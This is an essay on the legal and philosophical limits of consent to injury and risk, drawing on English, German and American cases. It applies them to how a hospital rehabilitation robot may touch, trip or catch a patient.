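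This argument wrongly treats "the risk" as a single thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 man in 200 carries an infection and that a carrier passes it on in 1 encounter out of 100. A woman who knows only those figures accepts a risk of 1 in 20,000. A man who knows he is a carrier exposes her to a risk of 1 in 100, which is 200 times greater. Her general knowledge doesn't cover this larger risk, which only he knows about.

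Weait is more persuasive about people who have specific grounds for suspicion, such as a partner's history of injecting drugs. If a woman thinks her partner is as likely as not to be a carrier, she knowingly accepts a risk of 1 in 200, half the actual risk of 1 in 100. It is hard to see why her consent should depend on him telling her that he is a carrier. The court made exceptions for a partner who had known the man while he was in hospital for treatment, or who might have heard from a friend, but Weait finds them too narrow.

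Parliament has since preserved the difference between infection and other injuries. Section 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 provides that consent to serious harm for sexual gratification is no defence. It makes an exception for sexually transmitted infections if the infected person agreed to sex "in the knowledge or belief" that the partner had one. The exception does not cover the most serious offence, which requires an intention to cause grievous harm. The infected person need not have learned of the infection from the partner, so the exception may cover a man who hides his diagnosis from someone who happens to know about it already, much as Penn was lucky that the escape artist he punched was willing.

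### Danger and injury in German law

German law draws the distinction more systematically. Under section 228 of the Criminal Code, injuring a consenting person is unlawful only if the act offends good morals despite the consent. The Federal Court of Justice has made this test fairly definite, though it sounds even vaguer than *Brown*. In 2004, the court ruled on the case of a man who had fatally choked his partner at her request. It held that a concrete danger of death makes an injury immoral but a sadomasochistic purpose alone does not, so the men in *Brown* would probably have fared better in Germany.

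When someone consents to a danger, German courts ask who controls it. An adult who knowingly injects himself with heroin endangers himself, and a friend who only got him the syringe is not guilty of killing him. If another person controls the danger, that person has to justify creating it.

The leading road-race judgment, from November 2008, concerned two drivers who raced on a public road with passengers in their cars. Both tried to overtake a third car at the same time, and one lost control and his passenger died. The passenger had gone along willingly, but because he was not driving, the court treated the case as endangerment by another person. It held that his consent could not justify putting his life in concrete danger.

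In the South African race case, Vorster's part in the race reduced his damages by a third. The German court was deciding whether to punish the drivers, so it had less reason to let them benefit from a passenger's enthusiasm.

Control is a good question to ask about machines. Ana can let go of the robot, but if it chooses the speed and the route, German law would probably not treat her as simply endangering herself.

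### Should there be limits at all?

In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) distinguishes procedural limits on consent, which concern how someone came to agree, from substantive limits, which concern what they agreed to. Coercion and ignorance are procedural problems. A rule that nobody can consent to torture, however free and well informed they are, is a substantive limit. Hyams mentions the 2003–4 German trial of Armin Meiwes, whose victim was willing to be eaten. Most people who hear of the case become sympathetic to substantive limits.

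The most obvious arguments for limiting consent to deliberate injury are that the injury is severe and irreversible. Removing an ear can damage a person's hearing, and a botched removal may paralyse part of the face. Yet surgeons amputate legs, which is worse, so severity cannot be decisive. More plausibly, a more serious injury needs a stronger reason. Defenders of the customer who wants his ear removed will ask who gets to judge that reason, since he presumably thinks it is good enough. They can add that boxers do not legally have to prove that a title is worth a brain injury.

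Another argument is that people who ask for serious injuries may not be choosing freely. The judges in *BM* thought that some customers for body modification would be mentally ill and many would be vulnerable. In *Hobday*, the judges noted that young and vulnerable people are particularly prone to cutting themselves. In *Brown*, Lord Templeman mentioned the use of drink and drugs to obtain consent.

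The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the best-known reply in *Harm to Self*, where he argues that the state may interfere with a dangerous choice to make sure it is voluntary, but may not overrule an adult whose choice is voluntary. The graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Hyams makes a similar point about competence with the example of a small girl who can validly agree to buy a chocolate mouse but not to have an operation. On Feinberg's view, doubts about a customer's state of mind justify checks but do not justify a ban.

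The evidence in *BM* described such checks. A British cosmetic surgeon must meet a patient at least twice and wait two weeks before operating, and watches for signs of mental illness. BM was not qualified to make these checks, which is a good reason to stop him even on Feinberg's view. His lack of qualifications is a weaker reason to ban the operation generally, although the expert witness said that no reputable surgeon would split a tongue.

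The public interest is the least convincing argument, at least as the courts have used it. Maiming a man was once a crime because it deprived the king of a soldier. On this theory, one Victorian authority explained, knocking out a front tooth was a maim but cutting off a nose was not. Modern judges refer instead to the cost of treating injuries, but rugby injuries also need hospital treatment. The majority in *Brown* feared infection and the corruption of young men. Their speeches suggest that distaste may also have influenced them, especially as the judges in *Wilson* said three years later that prosecuting the husband had served no useful purpose.

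The judges in *BM* also rejected the customers' appeal to autonomy. They said Ezechiel Lott could lawfully have cut off his own ear, but his autonomy did not extend to involving someone else in what would otherwise be a crime. This is circular, because the question was whether it should be a crime. A better argument is that the person holding the scalpel is also making a choice, and Lott's consent removes one objection to cutting without giving that person a good reason to do it. His request is a reason, but it may not be strong enough to justify removing an ear.

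A compromise would be to treat valid consent as always making the offence less serious, because the injurer has not violated the other person's rights. To be fully justified, the injurer would also need a good reason and would have to do more good than harm. English law already partly takes this approach, since *Hobday* confirms that consent can be a reason not to prosecute and is very relevant to the sentence. The compromise seems the most sensible position, provided that courts do not limit good reasons to popular pastimes.

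### Risks of equal expected harm

If there are limits on agreed injuries, should they also apply to accepted risks that are just as bad on average? Suppose a cut needing stitches counts as 1 unit of harm and permanent paralysis as 1,000. Someone who gives a willing friend such a cut causes 1 unit for certain. A stunt school that paralyses 1 customer in 1,000 causes the same expected harm per customer, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. In England, the friend's consent would be no defence for the cutter, but the school probably commits no crime if it is careful and honest about the odds.

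The arguments for limits do not explain this difference. If both had 1,000 customers, the cutter would leave 1,000 people with small scars, and the school would, on average, leave one person paralysed. Paralysis is far more severe, less reversible and more expensive for the public. People also understand a cut better than a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it is less certain that the school's customers know what they are agreeing to.

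Intention explains some of the difference. Simons and Cardi (2018), in *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*, hold that injuring someone on purpose is more culpable than causing the same injury negligently, other things being equal. The cutter has to injure the friend to succeed, whereas the school can put all its effort into preventing injuries, and its customers are still entitled to that effort. But other things are not equal if the friend wants the cut, because much of what is bad about deliberate injury is the contempt it shows for the victim's wishes, which is absent here.

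There are already limits on some accepted risks. The German court imposed one in the road-race case. Committees that review medical research reject some trials as too dangerous, however well the volunteers understand them. Duellists accepted only a risk of death and hoped to survive, but English law has treated the winner of a fatal duel as a murderer for at least four centuries. (The duel is a mixed case, because the loser accepted a risk and the winner was trying to shoot him.)

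The same considerations should apply to consent to risk and consent to harm, even if they do not always lead to the same verdict. A grave and irreversible loss needs a good reason whether it is certain or only fairly likely, and a small one needs much less justification, even if somebody causes it on purpose.

### Exceeding consent and withdrawing it

Consent to an injury covers only the particular injury agreed to. In *Brown*, one man received two brands on his thigh, and it was unclear whether he had agreed to the second or protested against it. If he had agreed only to the first, the second was inflicted without consent, even if the two looked alike. Consent is also missing if a different person inflicts the injury, or uses a more dangerous method, when that difference mattered to the agreement.

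American tort law is strict about going too far. Simons and Cardi give the example of a practical joker who sprays someone with a water pistol and is merely careless about how much the other person has agreed to. The joker is liable for battery. A driver who deliberately exceeds the speed limit by 50 miles an hour and kills someone is liable only for negligence. The joker has done far less harm, but he meant to wet his victim, and the driver did not mean to hit anyone. (Joking strangers may have a defence if they reasonably but wrongly believed that they had consent.)

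People can also withdraw consent. A boxer who agreed to twelve rounds may retire after the fourth. He may lose his prize money, but his opponent cannot keep hitting him because he signed a contract. Withdrawal applies only from then on, so it does not turn the first four rounds into an assault. The other person also cannot always just stop at once. If a patient under local anaesthetic changes her mind halfway through an operation, the surgeon should abandon the procedure but still has to close the wound.

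A safe word is a signal for withdrawing consent that people agree on in advance. It is useful when they have also agreed that ordinary protests do not count, for example because "no" is part of a game. It should be a word that nobody would otherwise say. Anyone who hears it must stop, and carrying on is no different from injuring a person who never consented.

The judges in *Brown* disagreed about the value of the men's code word. Lord Templeman took it as a sign that they knew how dangerous their activities were, but by that reasoning any safety precaution would count against the activity it makes safer. Lord Mustill thought that the men's prearranged ritual reduced the risk of going too far. Lord Templeman was right, though, that how well a safe word works depends on the circumstances and the people involved. It does not help someone who is too drunk, frightened or breathless to say it,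 or whose partner is too excited to listen. Silence therefore does not prove that the person still consents, and the other person has to keep watching for signs of trouble.

A safe word shouldn't replace ordinary language unless both people have agreed to that. A patient who shouts "stop" at a walking robot has withdrawn her consent, even if the manual lists "end session" as the official command.

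### The robot trips Ana on purpose

In case (c), the robot trips Ana to train her balance. If she has not agreed to this, she has been wronged, even though she accepted a 1 in 200 chance of falling. That figure was the chance of an accidental fall during ordinary walking practice.

The hospital could not defend deliberate trips by showing that they are safer. Suppose they lead to a fall in only 1 session out of 1,000, a fifth of the usual rate. Ana might well have agreed if someone had told her this, but nobody did, and her consent does not extend to a different act just because the risk is smaller. She can complain even if she does not fall, since battery includes offensive contact as well as harmful contact.

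The people who set the robot to trip patients would be the ones liable for battery. If the robot's software had learned by itself that tripping patients improves their balance, Ana would find battery hard to prove, because no person intended the contact. She would probably have to sue for negligence instead, even though the trip would be just as unwelcome to her.

Suppose instead that a physiotherapist explains the exercise and Ana agrees. The exercise is reasonable because physiotherapists sometimes unbalance patients on purpose, usually in a harness, to let them practise recovering their balance. Her agreement permits the robot to trip her, but she has agreed to the trip and a risk of injury, not to the injury. She has no complaint about the trip if the harness fails despite good care and she breaks her wrist, but she does have one if the robot sees that the harness is loose and trips her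 anyway.

She has to agree to the details in advance, because a warning before each trip would spoil the exercise. She should know roughly how often, how hard and where the robot will trip her. She has then consented to a surprise trip in the padded gym, but not to one at the top of the stairs. If she says "stop", the robot must stop tripping her, but it should keep holding her until she is steady.

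Some bruises may be practically certain over a long course of this training, and Ana can agree to those too. In England, if the bruises were more than trifling, she would be consenting to actual bodily harm, so the hospital would need to rely on the exception for proper medical treatment. That exception should protect a qualified physiotherapist who supervises a recognised exercise, but it might not protect a neighbour who builds a robot in his garage to trip her, even if Ana was just as willing.

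## Acting when consent is uncertain

If a physiotherapist explains the tripping exercise and Ana says yes, the hospital knows she agreed, but often it won't know whether a patient has consented. A patient may nod at a question she did not hear, fall asleep in her chair, or start to topple before anyone can speak to her. American tort law has three kinds of consent that can protect someone who acts in such a situation, and Simons ranks them by strength. Actual consent is the "gold standard", and people should rely on apparent or presumed consent only when they cannot get actual consent.

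### Actual consent

A person actually consents if she is willing for the conduct to occur. She can say so, or others can infer it from her behaviour, as when a patient comes for an annual check-up and lets the doctor take her pulse. Sometimes silence is enough. Simons borrows an example in which the chair of a board proposes meeting again next Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks up, they have all consented.

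Actual consent removes the wrong even if the person acting did not know about it, so Penn did not commit battery when he punched the willing escape artist. In an example from an older restatement of American law, a man tells one neighbour that everyone nearby is welcome to use his swimming pool. Another neighbour, who has not heard this, swims in it and may well not be trespassing.

Simons suggests testing whether someone actually consented by imagining that she later takes a reliable truth serum and is asked whether she was willing at the time. This is a good test for a court, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand whether to act.

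### Apparent consent

A person apparently consents if the actor reasonably believes that she is willing, even if she is not. The classic case is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, which a Massachusetts court decided in 1891. O'Brien was emigrating to Boston, and the ship's surgeon was vaccinating passengers who had no proof of vaccination. She waited in line with the other women and told the surgeon she had been vaccinated before. He said he could see no mark, and she held out her arm. She later sued over the vaccination and lost. The court held that the surgeon could be guided only by her "overt acts" (opinion reproduced in CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*).

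In Simons's version of the case, the passenger tells a friend beforehand that she does not want the vaccination. The nurse who vaccinates her is still not liable, but the passenger "has indeed been wronged" because she never gave permission. The nurse is like someone who hits an innocent stranger in reasonable but mistaken self-defence. So apparent consent protects the actor from liability, but the other person is still wronged. A decent nurse who learned the truth would apologise, even though she was not to blame.

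An actor's belief that the other person consents must be reasonable as well as sincere. Simons imagines Boris, who keeps kissing a woman on their first date while she repeatedly tells him to stop. Boris honestly thinks she does not mean it, but he is still liable for battery. The actor must also take reasonable steps to find out whether the other person is willing, which sometimes means asking.

Courts disagree about what evidence can make the belief reasonable. Geisinger (2021) reports in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?* that a minority require some affirmative act by the person touched, such as holding out an arm. Most also accept custom and circumstances. Simons sides with the majority and gives the example of Dana, who arrives at a dark, crowded party and hugs a stranger she mistakes for her wife. The stranger has her wife's height and hair colour and is wearing what looks like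 her wife's green dress. She did nothing to invite the hug, but Dana is not liable if the mistake was reasonable.

The majority rule is sensible for spouses at parties, but the minority rule is a better default for a machine. Dana will make this mistake perhaps once in her life, and will be deeply embarrassed. A hospital robot that mistakes one patient for another will probably repeat the error, and its makers could have fitted it with a wristband scanner.

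### Presumed consent

Suppose two acquaintances are camping. One falls asleep by the fire and begins to shiver when it dies down, so the other lays a sleeping bag over him. Nobody could reasonably believe that the sleeper has agreed to this, so neither actual nor apparent consent applies. The law still should not hold the other camper liable. Simons explains this by presumed consent, which requires that the actor have no reason to believe the person would have refused if asked, and that the actor be justified in going ahead without asking.

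The second condition matters most. Without it, a doctor could treat patients based on what most patients want, and people could skip asking whenever they felt confident of the answer. Simons thinks that contact may be justified if it is minor and either benefits the person touched or is customary, and the case is stronger if the person can easily object. Tapping a stranger on the shoulder in a cinema to ask her to turn off her phone meets this test, even if the tap happens to aggravate an old injury. Patting a teammate on the buttocks after a good shot also meets it, but the case is much less clear if another player's father does the patting.

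Some activities depend on surprise. Asking a friend for permission immediately before tickling her spoils much of the fun. Simons would not hold the tickler liable for a brief first attempt unless the tickler should have known that her friend would hate it, but once the friend says "stop" and plainly means it, continuing is battery. He contrasts this with a fairground that advertises a gentle boat ride and then sends monsters at the customers. Some customers would enjoy the ride more because of the surprise, but many would be very upset and unable to get off, so the fairground needs their agreement in advance.

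It is less clear whether acting on presumed consent still wrongs the person. The sleeping camper had a right not to be touched and did nothing to waive it. If he wakes up pleased, it seems odd to say that anyone wronged him. If he wakes up horrified, because he has a fear of being covered that nobody could have guessed, he has a complaint, though a minor one. Presumed consent seems to justify acting without permission rather than to be a kind of permission.

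Presumed consent is also less secure in law, and Geisinger notes a debate about whether the category reflects existing law at all. A 2019 draft of the new restatement ties it to "prevailing social norms", but there are hardly any norms yet about when a robot may touch someone. Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, was stricter. He would presume consent only if the evidence for it was overwhelming, there was no time to ask, and the act would prevent a serious loss rather than merely secure a benefit. Robot designers would do well to adopt Feinberg's version until people have settled what they expect from robots.

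### Consent over an objection

Courts have sometimes gone further and found consent in people who were refusing it. In Simons's example, Tony boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody must touch him. The driver asks everyone to move back, and Ben brushes against Tony while squeezing past. Ben is not liable, and lawyers have traditionally said that Tony's consent is "implied in law".

In about 2017, Simons still accepted this category within tight limits. A reasonable person would have to agree to the contact, the contact had to be trivial, and the social benefit of not needing permission had to be much greater than the intrusion. He conceded that the category sat "uneasily" with the others. By 2019, a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, of which Simons was the chief author, included advice to courts not to use it. In his 2026 article, he argues that the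 category "should be jettisoned entirely", according to the abstract on LexBlog. The Institute's members approved the provisions on actual, apparent and presumed consent in 2019 and an emergency rule in 2021, subject to editing, according to the American Law Institute's *Torts*. The finished volume came out in April 2026.

Dropping the category does not make Ben liable. The 2019 draft says that trivial contact with a clear social justification is not battery, but that this has nothing to do with consent "in any genuine sense". The new explanation is better because it gives the real reason Tony loses. Other passengers need to get to the back of the bus, and his objection is not important enough to stop them.

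The difference would matter in a robot's records. Suppose a delivery robot has to brush past someone like Tony in a hospital lift. If its software logs such contact as consensual, anyone who later reviews the log will wrongly conclude that no one objected. If it instead records that the robot overrode an objection, and why, a manager can count such cases and ask whether the robot should be using that lift at visiting time.

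### The emergency rule

A more serious reason for acting without an answer is that someone is about to be badly hurt. Simons treats the emergency rule as an especially compelling form of presumed consent, and quotes a draft that has four conditions:

- The actor must be trying to prevent or reduce a risk to the other person's life or health. A researcher who takes blood from an unconscious patient to finish a study is not covered, however urgent the deadline.
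- The actor must reasonably believe that the act is necessary, and that the risk substantially outweighs the person's interest in being left alone. In Simons's example, a man stops in the middle of the road to read a text message, and a passer-by tackles him out of the path of a car and breaks his arm. A broken arm is much better than being run over. If a shout would have been enough, the tackle was not necessary.
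- It must be necessary to act before anyone can practicably get consent, either from the person or from someone entitled to decide for them. Geisinger cites a Louisiana court that refused to apply the rule to a "precautionary measure", because nothing required the doctor to act immediately.
- The actor must have no reason to believe that the person would have refused. A surgeon who finds a signed refusal in the patient's wallet cannot rely on the rule.

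Under this rule, protection depends on what the actor reasonably believed, so a rescuer who pulls someone back from a car is still protected if the car would have missed.

A case from Rhode Island tests the fourth condition. LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes a man whom doctors were examining after a car accident. When they told him they wanted to wash fluid through his abdomen to look for internal bleeding, he became belligerent and tried to leave. They restrained him, sedated him and did the procedure. In 1993 the state's Supreme Court held that the emergency rule could apply. The man had refused in person, which appears to breach the condition, so the decision is defensible only if he was in no state to refuse. He had been drinking heavily, which made his refusal weak evidence of what he would have said sober, but it was still some evidence. If hospitals treated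 every angry patient as incompetent, the condition would not protect patients who angrily refuse treatment.

### Whether hypothetical consent is consent

Presumed consent and the emergency rule both rely on what someone would have said. Ronald Dworkin thought this was a mistake. He wrote against Posner that the consent a person merely would have given is "no consent at all", not even a weak version of it. For example, if you would have sold me your painting for £100 on Monday, I am not entitled to take it on Tuesday and leave £100 on the table. Dworkin had earlier made much the same objection to John Rawls's argument that principles of justice are those that people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society.

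David Enoch replied in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), which Simons quotes. Enoch proposes asking why actual consent matters in the cases where it does, and then whether hypothetical consent could address the same concerns. If the point of asking the camper is to make sure he gets what he wants, a good guess at his answer is enough when he is asleep, but even an accurate guess is not enough if the point is that he should be the one to decide.

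Dworkin is right that the sleeping camper hasn't consented to being covered up, since he gave nobody permission. But Enoch is right that his likely wishes are still a good reason to do it. Permission lets you do something pointless or even bad for the person who gave it, whereas acting on someone's likely wishes also requires some other justification, such as the cold.

Enoch and Simons disagree about two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions to survive. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse for religious reasons, and the other would refuse because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks that giving blood to the Christian Scientist is morally troubling and that giving it to the frightened man is much less so, because religion is central to how the first man understands himself, while the second might gladly be rid of his fear. Simons sees some force in this but is not convinced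 that it makes one transfusion permissible and the other not. He is more confident that the law should protect both patients equally if there is adequate proof that they would refuse in all circumstances. He thinks that if the frightened man has signed a form refusing blood, a doctor who ignores it should be liable for battery.

Simons has the better rule. Doctors are badly placed to rank their patients' reasons by depth, and some would be tempted to call any reason they disagreed with shallow. Enoch's intuition about the frightened man may also have a simpler explanation. The man is afraid of feeling the needle, which he won't feel while unconscious, so his refusal when awake is weak evidence of what he would want now. If he had signed a refusal that covered unconsciousness, this doubt would be gone, and it would be much harder to see why the doctor should treat him differently from the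 Christian Scientist.

### How sure an agent must be

One way to set a standard of evidence is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *W* be how bad it is to act on someone who is unwilling, and *L* how bad it is to hold back from someone who is willing. If *p* is the probability that the person is willing, acting is less bad in expectation when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pL*, that is, when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If taking a diner's plate too early is three times as bad as leaving an empty one, the waiter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the diner is willing. A surgeon needs to be more than 99 per cent sure if operating on an unwilling patient is 99 times as bad as postponing the operation for a willing one.

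The threshold formula explains why a smile may be enough evidence of consent to clear someone's plate but not to remove their appendix. But it gives the wrong answer in emergencies. If letting a willing patient die is ten times as bad as saving an unwilling one, the required probability of consent falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the doctor should give blood to a man who is 90 per cent likely to refuse it. One could avoid this by increasing *W*, the badness of treating an unwilling patient, for people with firm objections, but then the formula only repeats a judgment already made about how much a refusal counts. That judgment is explicit in the emergency rule, under which good evidence that the patient would refuse is enough to rule out treatment, though evidence that he would accept doesn't justify it by itself.

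The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. Suppose that 95 per cent of hip patients do not mind a robot's hand on their waist. A robot that relies on this figure will be right about 19 patients out of 20, but it will be wrong about the twentieth at every session. Simons's warning against acting on a "generally reliable predictive judgment" applies here, because the robot's mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. A patient who leans towards the robot's hand, by contrast, gives it evidence about her in particular.

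The same gesture can also be strong evidence in one place and weak evidence in another. A camera system that reads an outstretched arm as willingness might detect 95 per cent of willing people but also misread 20 per cent of unwilling ones. In a vaccination queue where 90 per cent of people are willing, the probability that someone it flags is willing is about 98 per cent (0.855/0.875). On a ward where only 10 per cent are willing, that probability falls to about 35 per cent (0.095/0.275), even though the system's detection and error rates are the same in both places.

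Philosophers have written much more about what consent is than about what someone needs to know before relying on it, which is the subject of Alexander Guerrero's *The Epistemology of Consent*. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019) answers the second question by changing what counts as consent. Bolinger argues that consent lets people find partners for valuable activities that would otherwise be too morally risky, and that it can do this only if people can observe whether others have consented. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent should be enough for consent, with firm limits on which behaviour counts as communicating it. On this view, O'Brien consented when she held out her arm, whatever she was thinking.

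Bolinger's proposal suits machines, which can check for a public signal but not for a private attitude. Its weakness is that people may send the signal by accident, so much depends on the limits placed on what counts as a signal. A hospital could not fairly announce that anyone who walks through the door agrees to be handled by robots, since people who need a hospital have to use the door. Manufacturers should not choose the signals alone, because they would profit from counting more acts as consent.

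Courts also differ on who loses if the evidence remains unclear. English courts usually require the injured person to prove that she did not consent, while Canadian courts require the defendant to prove that she did. American courts are divided, and the new Restatement takes no position. Geisinger argues for the Canadian rule because the English rule in effect treats a person's body as open to contact unless she can prove that she objected. This argument is even stronger for robots, because the hospital and the manufacturer hold the video and the logs, and Ana may remember only that something grabbed her.

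### A tattoo in Miami

In 2017 Gregory Holt and colleagues described a hard case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Paramedics brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to a Miami hospital. He had been drinking and had no identification or relatives with him. A tattoo on his chest read "Do Not Resuscitate", with the "Not" underlined and what looked like his signature beneath.

The doctors at first decided not to honour the tattoo, on the principle that they should not choose an irreversible path while uncertain. They gave him antibiotics, fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure, and supported his breathing with a mask. They called the hospital's ethics consultants, who advised them to honour the tattoo because it most probably expressed what he really wanted. The doctors then wrote an order not to resuscitate him. Later, social workers found his official Florida do-not-resuscitate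 form, which agreed with the tattoo. His condition worsened overnight, and he died without the doctors trying to revive him.

The ethics consultants' inference was reasonable, because few people would go to the trouble and pain of getting a signed tattoo about resuscitation without meaning it. But in 2012, doctors in California reported on a patient who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest and wanted to be resuscitated. He had gotten the tattoo after losing a poker bet when he was younger.

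Both Miami decisions seem right for the time when the doctors made them. When the man arrived, they did not know whether the tattoo was genuine, they could soon find out more, and treatment kept both options open. Taken literally, the emergency rule might have forbidden even temporary treatment, since a tattoo is a "reason to believe" that someone would refuse. The condition is better read as requiring a good reason, and as accepting weaker reasons when the actor has more time to check. Keeping a patient alive when in doubt is a good rule for the first hour, but it becomes a poor one if the treatment lasts a month. Even temporary treatment can be unwanted. The tattoo turned out to be genuine, so the doctors spent some hours doing things to a dying man that he may not have wanted.

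### Whether she agreed, and to what

An agent can be sure that someone agreed and still not know what she agreed to. In O'Brien's case, everybody in the queue knew what the surgeon was doing, and the doubt was about whether she had agreed at all. With a signed form, the doubt is usually about what the person agreed to. Ana's signature proves that she agreed to something, but if the form mentions only "balance training", it does not show whether she expected to stand on one leg or to have a robot trip her.

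An agent can be unsure both whether a person consented and what they consented to, and the two probabilities multiply. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure that Ana's nod meant yes, and thinks there is an even chance that a yes meant agreeing to be tripped and not just to walk. The probability that she agreed to be tripped is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Software that stores only the 90 per cent, in a field called "consent", loses the more important uncertainty, which is about what she agreed to.

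Uncertainty about consent is most serious when the robot cannot tell whether someone has accepted a risk of injury or agreed to be injured. Suppose Ana tells the robot, "I don't mind a few bruises." She may mean that she accepts the risk of bruises and hopes to avoid them, or that the robot may bruise her if it helps her recovery. The robot should assume the first meaning, which is more likely because many more people accept risks of injury than agree to injuries. It is also the safer assumption. If it is wrong, Ana misses some vigorous training until somebody clears up the misunderstanding, whereas wrongly assuming that she agreed to the bruises would lead the robot to injure her on purpose.

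Courts face uncertainty about consent after the harm has happened. Geisinger cites a 1966 case from Washington State in which a young man agreed to some horseplay and broke his neck. He could not recover damages because he had accepted the inherent risks of the horseplay, even though nobody intended the injury. Standard jury instructions in Missouri describe such a person as consenting to the acts "and the reasonable consequences thereof". That rule is workable for deciding who pays damages, but it would be dangerous to program into a robot because it treats a person who accepted a risk as having agreed to its results.

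### Waiters, vacuum cleaners and greeting cards

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, brought Simons's categories into research on human-robot interaction. They observe that earlier researchers had mostly measured people's preferences, such as wanting robots to approach from the front. But preferences alone do not determine what a robot may do, since a person who dislikes robots coming up from behind would presumably make an exception for one pushing her out of the way of a car.

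Their best example is a robot waiter that has to decide when to clear a plate. Customers seldom ask outright. The cues they describe fit the legal categories as follows:

| What happens | What the robot could rely on |
|---|---|
| The customer asks the robot to take the plate | Express actual consent |
| She pushes the plate away and leans back | Inferred actual consent |
| She has laid her knife and fork together by accident, as if she had finished | Apparent consent |
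| She is deep in conversation and has not touched her food for some time | Presumed consent, at most |
| She picks up her fork as the robot reaches for the plate | Nothing, so the robot should stop |

A customer can move down this table in a second, so a robot that checks for consent only once, before reaching, will take food from people who are still eating.

Other examples concern what a person has agreed to. At an expensive restaurant, the head waiter steps close to a guest and says, "May I?" The guest extends his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. Both understand what the guest has permitted, though neither mentioned the coat. The guest would be outraged if the waiter frisked him instead, but at an airport the same words and gesture would permit a frisk. In another example, a patient agrees to "cleaning" by letting a janitor into a hospital room after visitors have left. The janitor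 may throw away the empty food containers but not the greeting card beside them, even though both belong to the patient.

Sarathy and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a mechanism that can suppress even its automatic behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or turning to look at someone, when consent changes. They conclude that it also needs a good deal of common-sense knowledge about property and people's roles. This seems correct, though they propose it as a research programme, not a working system. Their categories of consent also include consent implied by law, and their example is a police officer who keeps an objecting driver at the scene of an accident. Designers should leave out this category, for the reasons that later led Simons to abandon it.

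### The robot grabs Ana to stop a fall

In case (d), Ana starts to fall, and the robot, which has no time to ask, grabs her arm and bruises it. She did not actually consent to being grabbed, because nobody had mentioned it, and she did nothing in that half-second that anyone could take for consent. The robot's operators therefore have to rely on the emergency rule.

On the facts as given, the robot was justified in grabbing Ana, and she has no claim for the bruise. It acted to protect her health, because a fall could have broken her new hip, which is far worse than a bruise. Nothing gentler would have stopped the fall, and there was no time to ask her. She was practising so that she could walk safely, and she gave no sign that she would rather fall than be grabbed. This does not mean that she agreed to the bruise, or that the robot may bruise her next time when a lighter grip would do.

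The verdict changes if Ana refused beforehand. Suppose she has fragile skin, or was once assaulted, and told the physiotherapist that she would rather fall than have a machine seize her. The robot should then let her fall, though it would be better for the hospital to offer her a harness or a human helper. Her refusal has to reach the software that controls the grab, because a note in her paper file would not stop the robot. Sarathy and colleagues ask for this suppression mechanism.

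False alarms are a harder case. If the robot grabs Ana whenever it calculates a 10 per cent chance of a fall, about nine in ten of those grabs will be unnecessary. That could still be reasonable if a fall is fifty times as bad as a grab. But if the robot grabs a patient every time she bends to adjust her slipper, she will soon object, and the hospital can then no longer presume that she would agree.

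Ana does have one fair complaint. The hospital had weeks to ask her, even though the robot had no time. The hospital knew that patients sometimes fell, and the manufacturer had built the robot to grab people, so both could foresee that it would one day grab someone like her. Mentioning this when she signed up would have taken only a sentence. The emergency justifies what the robot did as she fell, but it does not excuse the hospital for not asking her earlier.

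## Whether to ask first

If the hospital had asked Ana when she signed up, she would almost certainly have agreed to let the robot catch her. Simons holds that anyone who needs another person's permission should normally seek actual consent if they can feasibly get it, even when they are sure of the answer.

Asking can be worthwhile even when the answer seems obvious. A prediction usually reflects what most people want, and the person in front of you may be unusual. In one of Simons's examples, someone tries a form of sexual intimacy that most people would permit, without finding out whether this partner would. Even when the prediction is correct, the person may want to make the choice herself. A man who always orders the fish for his wife may be right every time about what she wants, and she may still wish he would let her order. People may also attach conditions to their consent. Ana might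 agree to let the robot catch her, but not by the left arm, where she has a drip.

Asking also affects who is responsible for the result. In a passage of *Harm to Self* that Simons quotes, Joel Feinberg says that if someone could have asked with little trouble or delay but didn't, presuming the other person was willing shifts none of the responsibility to that person, who keeps every right to complain. If Ana agrees to the robot's grip, she accepts the risk that it will bruise her, but if the hospital only guesses that she would agree, it takes that risk for her.

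### Feinberg's conditions for acting unasked

Feinberg would presume consent only when there is overwhelming evidence that the person is willing, no time to ask, and a serious loss to prevent. In his example, a truck is bearing down on a man who has his back to it, and there is no time even to shout. A bystander may push him out of the way, with some violence if necessary. The robot that grabbed Ana was in much the same position as the bystander.

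Dropping any one condition would allow an agent to act without asking in cases where most people would object. A surgeon who realises a week before an operation that a second procedure would prevent a stroke has strong evidence and a serious loss to avert, but also has time to ask. A robot that could ease a sleeping patient's stiff neck can't ask without waking him, but he loses very little if it leaves him alone.

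The evidence condition is the most debatable. The Miami doctors did not have overwhelming evidence that the man with the tattoo wanted treatment, though Feinberg could reply that they had a different reason to treat him while they checked. Feinberg also admits that the conditions are vague and will leave many troublesome borderline cases.

### Small touches and welcome surprises

If Feinberg's conditions were the only exception to the duty to ask, that duty would forbid many ordinary kindnesses, such as laying a sleeping bag over a shivering friend. Simons's exception for minor contact allows them. In another of his cases, a train passenger knows where a sleeping stranger wants to get off. As the stop approaches, she shouts, gets no response and shakes him by the shoulder, since she cannot ask his permission while he is asleep. Similarly, a hospital robot may have to tap a deaf patient on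 the arm before it can ask her anything.

The legal scholar Scott Hershovitz, whom Simons quotes, gives the best account of tapping a stranger on the shoulder. He says you should believe that you don't need permission, not that you have it.

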